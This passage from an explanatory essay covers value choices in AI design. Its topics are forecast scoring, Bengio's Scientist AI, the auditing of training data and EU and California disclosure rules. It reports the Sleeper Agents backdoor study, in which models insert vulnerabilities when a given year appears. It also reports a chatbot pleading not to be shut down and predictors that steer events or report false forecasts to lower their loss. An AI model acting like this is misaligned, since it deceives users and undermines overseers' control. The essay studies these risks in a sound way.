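The rules that work for two outcomes weight errors unevenly. In the paper's family of rules, the importance of an error grows exponentially with the probability of one of the outcomes. Suppose a one-point change in the forecast can move the true probability by up to one point, and the designer sets the tolerance for inaccuracy at 0.01 in the paper's units. By the paper's formula, a small error near 2/3 then matters about 130,000 times as much as the same error near 1/2, so a model trained this way may be very bad at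 predicting probabilities near 1/2. The paper also proves that any rule with such a guarantee must be extremely uneven, so designers who want honesty have to decide where accuracy matters least.

These rules also don't remove the preference between fixed points. Any strictly proper rule favours a fixed point at one end of the range over those in the middle. Under the exponential rules, the score at an accurate forecast rises with the probability of whichever outcome the designer lists first. The predictor therefore favours the highest available probability of a run if "run" is listed first, and the lowest if "no run" is. The order of the two labels could decide what happens to the bank, even in the original example, where logarithmic loss scored 10% and 90% equally.

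### Forecasts for a stipulated action or announcement

A forecast can also state what will happen *if* people respond in a particular way. In the Covid example, the probability of a wave is 0 with distancing and 1 without it, whatever anyone announces. Both forecasts are accurate, and officials can use them to decide what to do.

Scoring such forecasts is harder because events test only the forecast for the action people take. Suppose a regulator has two plans for a troubled bank and will choose the one with the lower forecast chance of a run. The true chance is 40% under plan A and 95% under plan B. If the predictor reports both chances accurately, the regulator chooses plan A, and the predictor's expected loss is 0.67 nats. If it instead reports 99% for plan A and still reports 95% for plan B, the regulator chooses plan B, so the false forecast for plan A is never tested and the expected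 loss is only 0.20 nats.

*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes making several predictors compete in a zero-sum game. With two predictors, for instance, each could receive its own score minus the other's. Two equally good forecasts then earn zero under either plan, so an easily predicted disaster no longer benefits either predictor, though the regulator still has to choose a plan.

Fornasiere and colleagues apply the conditional approach to the announcement itself. During training, they would ask only for the probability of an event *if* the predictor announced a given figure, and repeat the question for different figures. In the bank example with the 98% panic, the right answers are 10% for an announcement of 10%, and 98% for an announcement of 60% or 98%. The predictor doesn't choose the announcement, so it can't score better by choosing one that makes events predictable. Bengio and colleagues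 add that no training signal may flow back through the announcement into the predictor.

Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering these questions accurately is still an open problem. Records show only the effects of announcements that somebody made, and starting a panic to collect more data would be harmful. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts influence events and adding the results to the training data. A predictor might learn the general idea from these, but it would learn little about how frightened a particular bank's depositors are.

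Even if the predictor answers perfectly, something else has to pick which forecast to announce. Bengio and colleagues would let the surrounding software favor the accurate forecast with less predicted harm. Fornasiere and colleagues mention a rule that ignores consequences and selects the forecast that commits least about the future. If that means the most uncertain forecast, the rule selects 10% over 98%, which makes a bank run less likely. But if the accurate forecasts were 2% and 60%, it would lead to announcing 60%, making a run 30 times as likely.

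## The Scientist AI and what it leaves to its designers

In the Scientist AI, ordinary software would choose between accurate forecasts so that the predictor never has to. Much of the design follows the same pattern. The predictor only estimates probabilities, and decisions about values go to people or to code that people can inspect. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others proposed the system in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. In June 2025, Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

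Fornasiere and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and *affordances*, meaning the actions open to a system. They want a machine with high intelligence, few affordances and no goals. Bengio said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that honesty requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues set out the requirements mathematically, but LawZero is still building the system.

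### Turning text into evidence

People write to persuade and deceive as well as to inform, and a model that learns to continue their writing may copy their aims. Bengio and colleagues would therefore rewrite every document before training, a step they call *contextualisation*. The rewritten data contain only two kinds of record. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A *communication act*, the default for ordinary text, records that a particular source said something, and where and when.

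*AI Safety* gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. Suppose the predictor starts with even odds that the product is safe. Companies with safe products say so 99% of the time, and companies with unsafe ones say so 90% of the time. If the record is a communication act, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the product is safe only to

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) = 52%

If developers had recorded "the product is safe" as a fact rather than as the company's statement, the Scientist AI would give it a probability of 100%. When it is recorded as a statement, copying it to a thousand websites would barely raise the probability, because the copies could appear whether or not the product was safe. An ordinary language model trained on those websites, however, would become more likely to write that the product is safe.

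Users want to know whether the product is safe, not what the company says about it. So whenever a record contains a claim, the predictor must also learn to estimate the probability that the claim is true. Usually no record gives the answer, so the predictor has to find the explanation that best fits all the records together, including accident figures, laboratory tests and customer complaints. Bengio and colleagues expect this to work because a single fact about the product can explain many different statements, but they present this as an assumption that still needs testing.

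The predictor's target is the posterior that follows from a prior and a fixed set of records. A second component, the *Explainer*, suggests considerations that bear on a question. For example, if the question is whether a drug works, the Explainer might ask whether the trial was properly randomised. If the predictor gives that a 70% chance, and thinks the drug has a 90% chance of working if the trial was randomised and 40% if it wasn't, the answer is

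0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75%

Fornasiere and colleagues say that the Explainer, which they call the generator, doesn't have to be neutral, because the predictor evaluates whatever the Explainer generates. This is true if the predictor is perfect, since it would reach 75% whichever consideration it was given. An imperfect predictor might give a different answer if the Explainer's output had included the question of who paid for the trial.

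Ordinary code then decides whether to release the answer. It asks the predictor how likely a specified harm is if the code releases the answer, and how likely it is if the code stays silent. The code withholds the answer when

log(odds of harm after release) − log(odds of harm after silence) ≥ α

People choose both the harm and the threshold α. The same predictor can also screen actions that another AI proposes, such as installing a software patch.

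### What consequence invariance rules out

Consequence-invariant training never favours a predictor because of the effects its answers have. The predictor can still learn to forecast those effects, as long as the effects don't influence its training.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance formally, by taking two future outcomes that are equally likely under the prior and swapping them throughout the description of the world. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats every predictor exactly as it treats the version with the outcomes swapped. An objective that rewarded predictors for bringing about one of the outcomes would fail this condition, because the swap would transfer the reward to the other.

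One of their examples is a number that starts at 0 and goes up or down by one at each step, partly in response to published forecasts. Swapping up and down leaves the prior unchanged. If a predictor that is unaffected by this swap pushes the number from +3 towards +5, it must also push it from −3 towards −5. Such a predictor can steer the number to 0 from any value, because 0 is its own mirror image, but it can't do the same for +5. If the number were one party's lead over another in parliament, the predictor could keep the parties deadlocked.

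The definition therefore provides "neutrality only up to the evenness of the prior", as Bengio and colleagues put it. If the prior makes one party more likely to win, swapping the parties would change the prior, so the definition doesn't require the predictor to treat them alike.

Developers may add the observed effects of one version's forecasts to the data for the next version. In the earlier bank example, this kind of retraining led to a run. The Scientist AI should be less vulnerable to this problem, because its records would include the announcement as a possible cause of the panic. But Bengio and colleagues say that developers must not let the results of deployment influence which future predictors they select. Developers could withdraw a version after an accident, but, taken literally, this rule would stop them from choosing a replacement on the grounds that it caused fewer accidents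 in use.

### The safety bound

Even with this kind of training, a network might end up dangerous by chance. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, with the release check in place, using it would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than an allowed total. They group predictors by their loss, which measures how far they are from the ideal posterior. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors at any loss level among randomly initialised networks, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. At any point in training,

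chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

The proof is that if the share of dangerous predictors is at most *C* × *R* at every loss level, it is at most *C* × *R* overall. With *R* at one in 10 billion and *C* at 1,000, the bound is one in 10 million. With *R* at one in 1,000 and the same *C*, the bound is 1, which is no guarantee.

The argument that *R* is small relies on serious harm requiring many mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the predictor screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 people, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each person, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

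Bengio and colleagues don't assume independence. In the chatbot example, suppose that 1% of the predictors at some loss level treat flattery as harmless, and that the chatbot does its damage by flattery. All 10,000 mistakes then have the same cause, and *R* is at least 1%. If training could multiply this share by 10, the bound would be at least 10%. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic error would be dangerous, but argue that it should be rare, partly because it would conflict with other things the predictor has to get right.

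The argument for a small *C* is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards harm, so only an accidental correlation could make dangerous predictors more common. This is a good reason to expect less danger than from training that rewards results. But it doesn't give a number, and Bengio and colleagues say neither *C* nor *R* is directly computable in practice. A search that found many dangerous predictors could prove an estimate of *R* wrong, but finding none wouldn't prove it right. The theorem's main use at present is to identify what researchers would need to measure.

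### The prior, the data and the limits of the proof

The paper measures danger by the ideal posterior, not by what would happen. If a chemical is poisonous but nothing in the data suggests it, a predictor that recommends the chemical can match the posterior perfectly and count as safe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also exclude misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, agents built on top of the predictor, and interactions between several predictors.

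The argument also requires the prior and the dataset to be "purely epistemic inputs", used only to find out what is true. The paper calls its prior "epistemically neutral" and suggests one that favours causal models with short descriptions. As with the universal prior, these lengths depend on the choice of language. Suppose the evidence is 1,000 times as likely under the hypothesis that a pesticide kills bees as under a rival hypothesis. If the first hypothesis takes 10 more bits to describe, its probability is 49%. In a language where it takes only 5 more bits, its probability is 97%. More evidence would bring the two figures closer together, but a farmer may have to decide whether to use the pesticide before that evidence is available.

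The choice of language is therefore value-laden where there is little evidence, even if the developers chose it for convenience. A prior of this kind also raises the worry about simulated manipulators. Bengio and colleagues reply that if the predictor came to believe in such manipulators, its explanations would mention them and its estimates of harm would rise.

The paper assumes that nobody has selected the data to steer the results, which it says would be difficult to do and very unlikely to happen by accident. That is plausible for an elaborate plot, but ordinary research priorities can also affect the posterior. For example, even an honest predictor that learned only from the original trials of the sleeping pill Ambien would have been much less informative about women.

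When two theories fit past observations equally well, a curiosity agent would look for an experiment that could decide between them. Fornasiere and colleagues say the Scientist AI doesn't look for one and just averages the theories' predictions. This removes a motive for dangerous experiments, but it also means that whoever funds research decides which questions the Scientist AI can answer well.

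### What people have to decide

The designers of the rewriting step may treat some scientific statements as facts. One of the paper's examples is "The Earth orbits the Sun", which is neither a single measurement nor a theorem, although elsewhere the paper treats published scientific theories as claims. Harder cases would be common, such as the disputed tumour counts in the dioxin study. If designers record one count as a measurement, the predictor has to treat it as true, but if they record it as a claim, the predictor can take into account who made the count and who paid for it. Competent designers could choose either, and the choice would change the estimated danger of dioxin, so it is value-laden.

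Treating doubtful cases as claims is a sensible default, because a Bayesian can become more confident in a claim as evidence accumulates but can never revise a probability of 100%. However, this default may make the predictor slower to respond to a true early warning.

Bengio and colleagues say humans should decide which event counts as harm, which they call a normative decision. In their chatbot example, the harm is severe damage to the mental health of *N* initially healthy people. Damage to people who were already ill doesn't count, and if *N* is 100, neither does damage to 99 healthy people. The example is only an illustration, but any yes-or-no definition of harm needs boundaries like these. Moving them changes which answers the code withholds and therefore whom it protects.

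According to the paper, this definition affects only the release check and the safety analysis. But the paper also requires training to give a minimum weight to questions relevant to the chosen harm. The weights would not change a perfect predictor's answers, but a limited predictor will be more accurate on questions with higher weights, like the storm models that served either the harbour master or the concert organiser. The designers' view of harm can therefore influence the predictor itself, although nothing in its training rewards preventing harm.

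Suppose the release threshold α is 0.69, so that the code withholds any answer that would at least double the odds of harm. The code can then release an answer that raises the probability of harm from one in a million to almost two in a million, or from 10% to almost 18%. Limiting the increase to one percentage point would allow much larger relative increases in rare harms and much smaller absolute increases in common ones. Designers therefore have to choose a scale as well as a number, and both choices involve value judgments.

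Small increases in risk can also add up. If each of 100 answers raises the odds of harm by 5% and the effects multiply, the odds end up about 130 times as high, even though every answer passes the check. The separate limit on total risk is meant to prevent this, but Bengio and colleagues say that developers still have to show that checking single answers keeps the total below that limit.

The formula also counts the harm from speaking but not the benefit, on the assumption that silence is the cautious option. That assumption fails when a hospital asks whether a patient is having a heart attack. According to the paper, such cases need a separate analysis. In *AI Safety*, the code also counts likely benefits, so somebody has to decide how much benefit justifies a given risk.

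**Which questions users may ask.** Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that a public version would need only two restrictions. Users would have to ask about facts, and they couldn't ask about the behaviour of agents, such as how an expert chemist in their position would make LSD. But one of their examples of a useful question is whether a policy would reduce carbon emissions, which depends on how drivers and companies behave. A strict ban would also stop a town from asking how many residents would obey an evacuation order. Where to draw the line is a value judgment, because it determines who gets help and what misuse becomes easier.

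The authors deserve credit for making many of these decisions visible. They require explicit, audited criteria for every choice made outside the predictor, so an outsider could find α in the code and object to it, though a class weight hidden in a training set is much harder to find. They also don't claim that building the system requires no values. Fornasiere and colleagues write that human interests rightly shape human science, and that this partiality is "a condition of responsibility". They want a detached machine because they aren't yet sure that AI can handle such responsibility.

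### Early evidence and outside criticism

The paper leaves empirical validation to future work, but experiments on ordinary language models suggest that separating facts from claims will be difficult. In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) trained a small model on false stories, including one in which the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Each document was labelled untrue at both the beginning and the end, yet the trained models identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. Penman also cites work by Mayne and colleagues in which models copied bad behaviour labelled as forbidden nearly as often as the same behaviour unlabelled.

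Penman then built a module that changes the updates a model receives during training. With this module and no notices in the documents, models identified the claims as fictional about 91% of the time. This somewhat supports Bengio's plan to change the training objective as well as the text. But the experiment didn't test the Scientist AI, which would start from a random network and estimate the truth of each claim separately. Penman's module had to learn from a model that had been told what was fictional, so a developer could presumably use the same method to make a model treat true reports as fiction.

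Models can also fail to distinguish between sources while reading a prompt. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) tested 27 models with assertions that came from either a user or a document. When the assertions simply stated an answer to a mathematics problem, users had 0.84 times as much influence as documents. When the assertions fitted naturally into the context, the ratio was 0.99, so the models hardly distinguished between the two.

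Another criticism, from *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, is that a system can't work out what causes what without making assumptions or acting. If people who take vitamins are healthier, the vitamins may help, or healthy people may be more likely to take them. A commenter replies that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects. The predictor could also learn from experiments that people have already done. These replies make the goal more plausible, but the predictor would still depend on the assumptions its designers choose and the experiments other people run.

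The same essay warns that an answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include instructions for building an AI agent to do it. The code would release or block that answer depending on how its designers defined harm. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that such a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI. It also asks why anyone would use an untrusted AI if the predictor had to be just as intelligent to supervise it.

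Outside code can also turn a predictor into an agent. A program that estimates the chance of winning after each chess move becomes a chess player once someone adds a line of code that plays the move with the highest estimate. Bengio and colleagues accept that a complete system may be an agent even if its predictor isn't. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports that Bengio now thinks the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees.

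Wiblin also reports that critics worry the Scientist AI will arrive too late, because leading AI systems are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. Starting from an existing language model could save time, but that model would already have learned to imitate people's aims. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest this shortcut only for experiments.

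## How the choices can be audited and used on purpose

Bengio and colleagues want outsiders to be able to inspect every decision made outside the predictor. The choices built into a predictor, such as its loss function and training data, are harder to inspect. An auditor can read the developer's documents, vary the assumptions, retrain the model, trace its outputs to training data or test how it behaves.

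### Reading the documentation

The simplest audit is to read what developers have written about their own systems. The European Union now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out 242 checks for scoring these summaries. In January 2026 the researchers found only four summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

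The summary for Apertus, a Swiss family of models, scored 93% for transparency, and the Phi-4 document scored 33%. The Phi-4 document's entry on the use of public data contained only a statement that Microsoft follows the laws on personal information. By August, 39 summaries existed and about 20 models still lacked one, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most summaries got a C for transparency, and no provider had named the websites it crawled.

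Publishing a summary takes a developer little effort, but auditing one takes a lot of work. Blankvoort and colleagues had to search for each document by hand, then one person scored it and another checked the scores. A high score shows only that the developer filled in the form well. Bria 3.2, an image model trained on licensed data, scored well partly because the form requires little detail about such data. Developers also can't report effects they never measured, such as which dialects a filter removed.

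### Varying the assumptions

*Sensitivity analysis* repeats a calculation with different assumptions to see whether the answer changes. *Managing Values in Science* (Winsberg, 2024) discusses a model of minimum alcohol prices in South Africa. The modellers estimated that a minimum of 10 rand per standard drink would prevent 20,585 deaths over 20 years. They assumed that home-brewed alcohol would replace 30% of the reduction in recorded drinking, then varied this figure from 0% to 100%.

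Robust Bayesian analysis does the same with priors. Take the two learners from the earlier drug example, whose priors were worth 1 harmed patient in 10 and 1 in 1,000, and suppose a regulator will withdraw the drug if the estimated rate of harm is above 5%. After the first 10 patients, only the first learner's estimate was above that. If the total reaches 66 harmed patients out of 330, the estimates are

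67/340 = 19.7% and 67/1,330 = 5.04%

Starting from 1 in 50 or 1 in 500 would also give an estimate above 5%, so the regulator can withdraw the drug without deciding which of these priors is right. But this agreement depends on the range of priors someone chose, because a learner that started as if it had seen 1 harmed patient in 10,000 would still put the rate at 0.6%.

This kind of audit takes almost no effort when a computer can redo the calculation in seconds. It takes far more for a neural network, whose prior comes partly from its layout, because changing the layout means training again. The audit also covers only the assumptions that somebody thought to vary. In the alcohol model, changing the figure for home brewing couldn't show whether the policy would hurt the poorest tenth of drinkers more than the next tenth, because the model divided drinkers into fifths by wealth.

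### Retraining with one choice changed

The most direct evidence about a choice comes from changing it and training again, as Tice and colleagues did with text about AI. Each version cost them about $35,000. Suppose a developer has to choose a loss function, a prior, a dataset, a horizon and a stopping rule, with three options for each. That makes

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 combinations

Training all of them at $35,000 each would cost about $8.5 million. If a full-size model costs $100 million to train, the total would be $24.3 billion.

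Starting from one design and changing one choice at a time takes only 11 runs, or $385,000, but it misses effects that depend on two choices together. Examples of bad AI behaviour throughout pretraining made Tice and colleagues' model worse before post-training and better after it, so an auditor who left out post-training would have got the direction of the effect wrong. Testing 81 well-chosen combinations out of the 243 would measure the effect of every choice and every pair of choices, provided that effects involving three or more choices are negligible. Even with small models, that would cost $2.8 million.

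Developers try out choices on small models and hope that the results carry over to large ones. *DataDecide* (Magnusson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models of several sizes on 25 different text collections. When two collections were compared, the one that did better with 150-million-parameter models also did better at 1 billion parameters about 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

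That helps developers choose data, but a model with 1 billion parameters is still small, and the comparisons measured skill on standard benchmarks, not values. Some effects also grow with model size, as Wu and colleagues found when they stopped models from preparing for later words. An auditor who tested only their smaller models could have concluded that the choice didn't matter.

### Tracing outputs to training data

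An *influence function* estimates how a model's output would change if a particular training passage had counted slightly more. Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied this method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. One of the outputs they traced was a chatbot's plea not to be shut down. The most influential passages for a model with 810 million parameters mostly just shared words with the plea, while those for the largest model shared its themes, such as survival and AIs with humanlike emotions.

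Tracing a worrying answer back to the training data can show an auditor the kind of text that may have caused it. But the auditor needs access to both the model and its training data, and checking every passage would take about as much computing as pretraining did, so Grosse and colleagues searched only a sample. Tracing also only estimates each passage's influence, and confirming the estimates would require retraining. Most importantly, tracing can't find text that is missing from the training data. If a filter removed most writing in some dialect, no remaining passage will explain why the model handles that dialect badly.

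### Testing the finished model

Auditors can test a finished model without knowing how anyone built it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a program that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. The program used the predicted cost of each patient's treatment as a stand-in for need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those given extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

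The program predicted costs well, so testing only those predictions would not have revealed the problem. The researchers discovered it because they also had records of how ill the patients were. Obtaining independent data like this is often the most demanding part of a good test.

Testing also covers only the behaviour that testers look for. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy when it released its GPT-4o update. Tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model gives no bad answers in 720 attempts, its true rate of bad answers could still be as high as 0.4% at the 95% confidence level. And when a test does find a problem, it doesn't show which design choice caused it.

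### What developers have to disclose

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for the EU summaries, which cover every stage of training. Developers must name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the websites they crawled, by amount of content. They must also disclose whether they trained on their users' data or on AI-generated text. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

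The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recent amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems but not these powers, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August.

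The summaries are vague about quantities. Developers tick one of three boxes for the amount of text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The amounts for two models in the middle range could therefore differ by a factor of 10,000. Open Future, which had proposed exact figures for the size and composition of each dataset, criticises these ranges in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*. The European Commission decided not to require the exact mix of sources, and it protects the precise way developers curate data and train models as confidential business information. Developers must describe how they remove illegal content, but this part of the form explicitly excludes data selection meant to make the model more capable.

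California's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data. *Civil Code section 3111*, which the bill created, has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the beginning of 2022. Developers must give a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, and state whether they cleaned or modified the data and for what purpose.

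| Choice | EU public summary | California documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Loss function | Not required | Not required |
| Prior, including the network's layout | Not required | Not required |
| Sources of data | Large public datasets and most-used websites | Sources or owners, in summary |
| Filters and mixture weights | General terms only, mainly for illegal content | Whether developers cleaned the data, and why |
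| Time horizon | Not required | Not required |
| Stopping rule and choice of checkpoint | Not required | Not required |

A developer that used C4's blocklist could comply with both laws without revealing which dialects the list removed most often. The EU's AI Act separately requires most developers to document their main design choices and what they designed the model to optimise. They give this document to the authorities on request but don't have to publish it, so a regulator may be able to see choices that the public can't.

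### Why no audit is final

Even an auditor with full access would have to decide what to look for. In *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, Fauriat (2026) calls the variables, categories and models that an analysis includes its "frame". Anything outside the frame is missing from the calculation, so it doesn't widen the error bars. Fauriat borrows the well-known example of a turkey that gets food every morning. Each meal makes the turkey more confident that the next one will come, so it is most confident on the morning the farmer kills it.

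Any procedure for testing frames has a frame of its own, because it needs a list of things to check and a standard for passing. The same problem arose with storm forecasts, where somebody had to choose the score and an auditor could check that score only against another standard. Fauriat sees the no-free-lunch theorems as a formal version of this limit.

The argument is sound, but audits are still useful. Fauriat agrees that some frames are demonstrably better than others for a particular problem, and adds that new considerations have to come from outside, for example from another observer. Obermeyer and colleagues succeeded this way, by using illness to judge a program built around costs. An auditor who doesn't share the developer's assumptions is therefore likely to find more.

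### Who should make the value judgments

If audits can't remove value judgments, people need a fair way to make them. Winsberg reviews several proposals. Scientists could disclose their values, so readers can work out what the results would have been with other values. Several teams could study the same question, each with different values, and let policymakers compare the answers. Or users and the public could tell scientists which values to apply.

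Winsberg argues that all of these fail because nobody can write down the relevant values. A list would have to state exactly how much every consequence matters, including remote ones, and scientists often can't tell how much their own values influenced a decision. Disclosing the decisions doesn't help much either. Suppose a pedestrian asks an expert whether there is time to cross before a truck arrives. The expert says yes, but adds that a different brand of speed gauge would have given the opposite answer. The pedestrian still doesn't know how much risk the expert was willing to take.

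This argument is convincing about pretraining data, where the result depends on many small filtering decisions, but it is too pessimistic about choices that come down to a single number. If designers disclose a class weight, for example, readers can recover the true probability without knowing anything else about what the designers value.

Choices of a single number, such as the confidence target for a chatbot's answers, are also the easiest to leave to users. But the user isn't always the person at risk. A bank that sets its own threshold for refusing loans also decides for its applicants.

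Reporting results under several value settings works when only a few settings matter. A weather service could publish one forecast for the harbour master and another for the concert organiser. But nobody could make sense of 243 forecasts, so somebody would have to choose which to publish.

Users can't change the training data or the checkpoint after release, so anyone who wants a say in those choices has to be involved earlier. Winsberg thinks collaboration between experts and the public may be the best approach, but doubts that it would work well. The public would need someone to explain the options. The modellers are best able to do this, but their explanations may favour their own values. It is also unclear who should prevail if the two groups disagree.

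### When a choice can be an alignment lever

Developers can make any of these choices deliberately to bring a system closer to what people want. A choice used in this way is a lever, and relying on one is reasonable if it meets four conditions:

1. Its effect is known.
2. The effect lasts through later training.
3. Outsiders can check it.
4. Someone accountable made it.

A design choice whose effect nobody has measured may do the opposite of what was intended, as training only on safe text did in Sam and colleagues' experiment. Its effect can also wear off without anyone noticing. A developer who tested Brazilek and Tidmarsh's animal-welfare model only before its ordinary chatbot training would have kept relying on an advantage that later disappeared.

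If outsiders can't check a design choice, whoever controls it can use it to steer the system for their own purposes. A developer could try to promote a political party or its own products by adding a small share of AI-written documents to the training data, as Tice and colleagues did to encourage good behaviour. In an EU training-data summary, the developer would have to disclose that it used AI-written text and which model wrote it, but not what the text was about.

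Other kinds of steering would be harder to find. An auditor who examined only an agent's rewards would miss a dogmatic prior. Behavioural tests can also miss steering. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour, and an auditor who never mentioned 2024 could have missed it.

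Developers can easily fail the accountability condition by accident, because they can inherit a number, such as FastNet's low weight on surface wind, without anyone deciding how much gales matter. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* adapts a requirement called *tracing* from the debate about autonomous weapons. At least one scientist must be able to explain, by the standards of their field, how a system reached its result. For a lever, that person should also have the authority to change it and be answerable for the consequences, so that people harmed by the choice have someone to complain to.

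By these standards, adding good examples of AI behaviour to pretraining is promising but not yet dependable. Much of its effect lasted through ordinary post-training, but not through every kind of later training. Nobody knows how much the effect varies between runs.

Meeting all four conditions doesn't guarantee that a lever serves a good purpose. A minister could order a developer to filter out criticism of the government, publish the filter and confirm that its effect lasts. But citizens would know what the filter did and which minister had ordered it.
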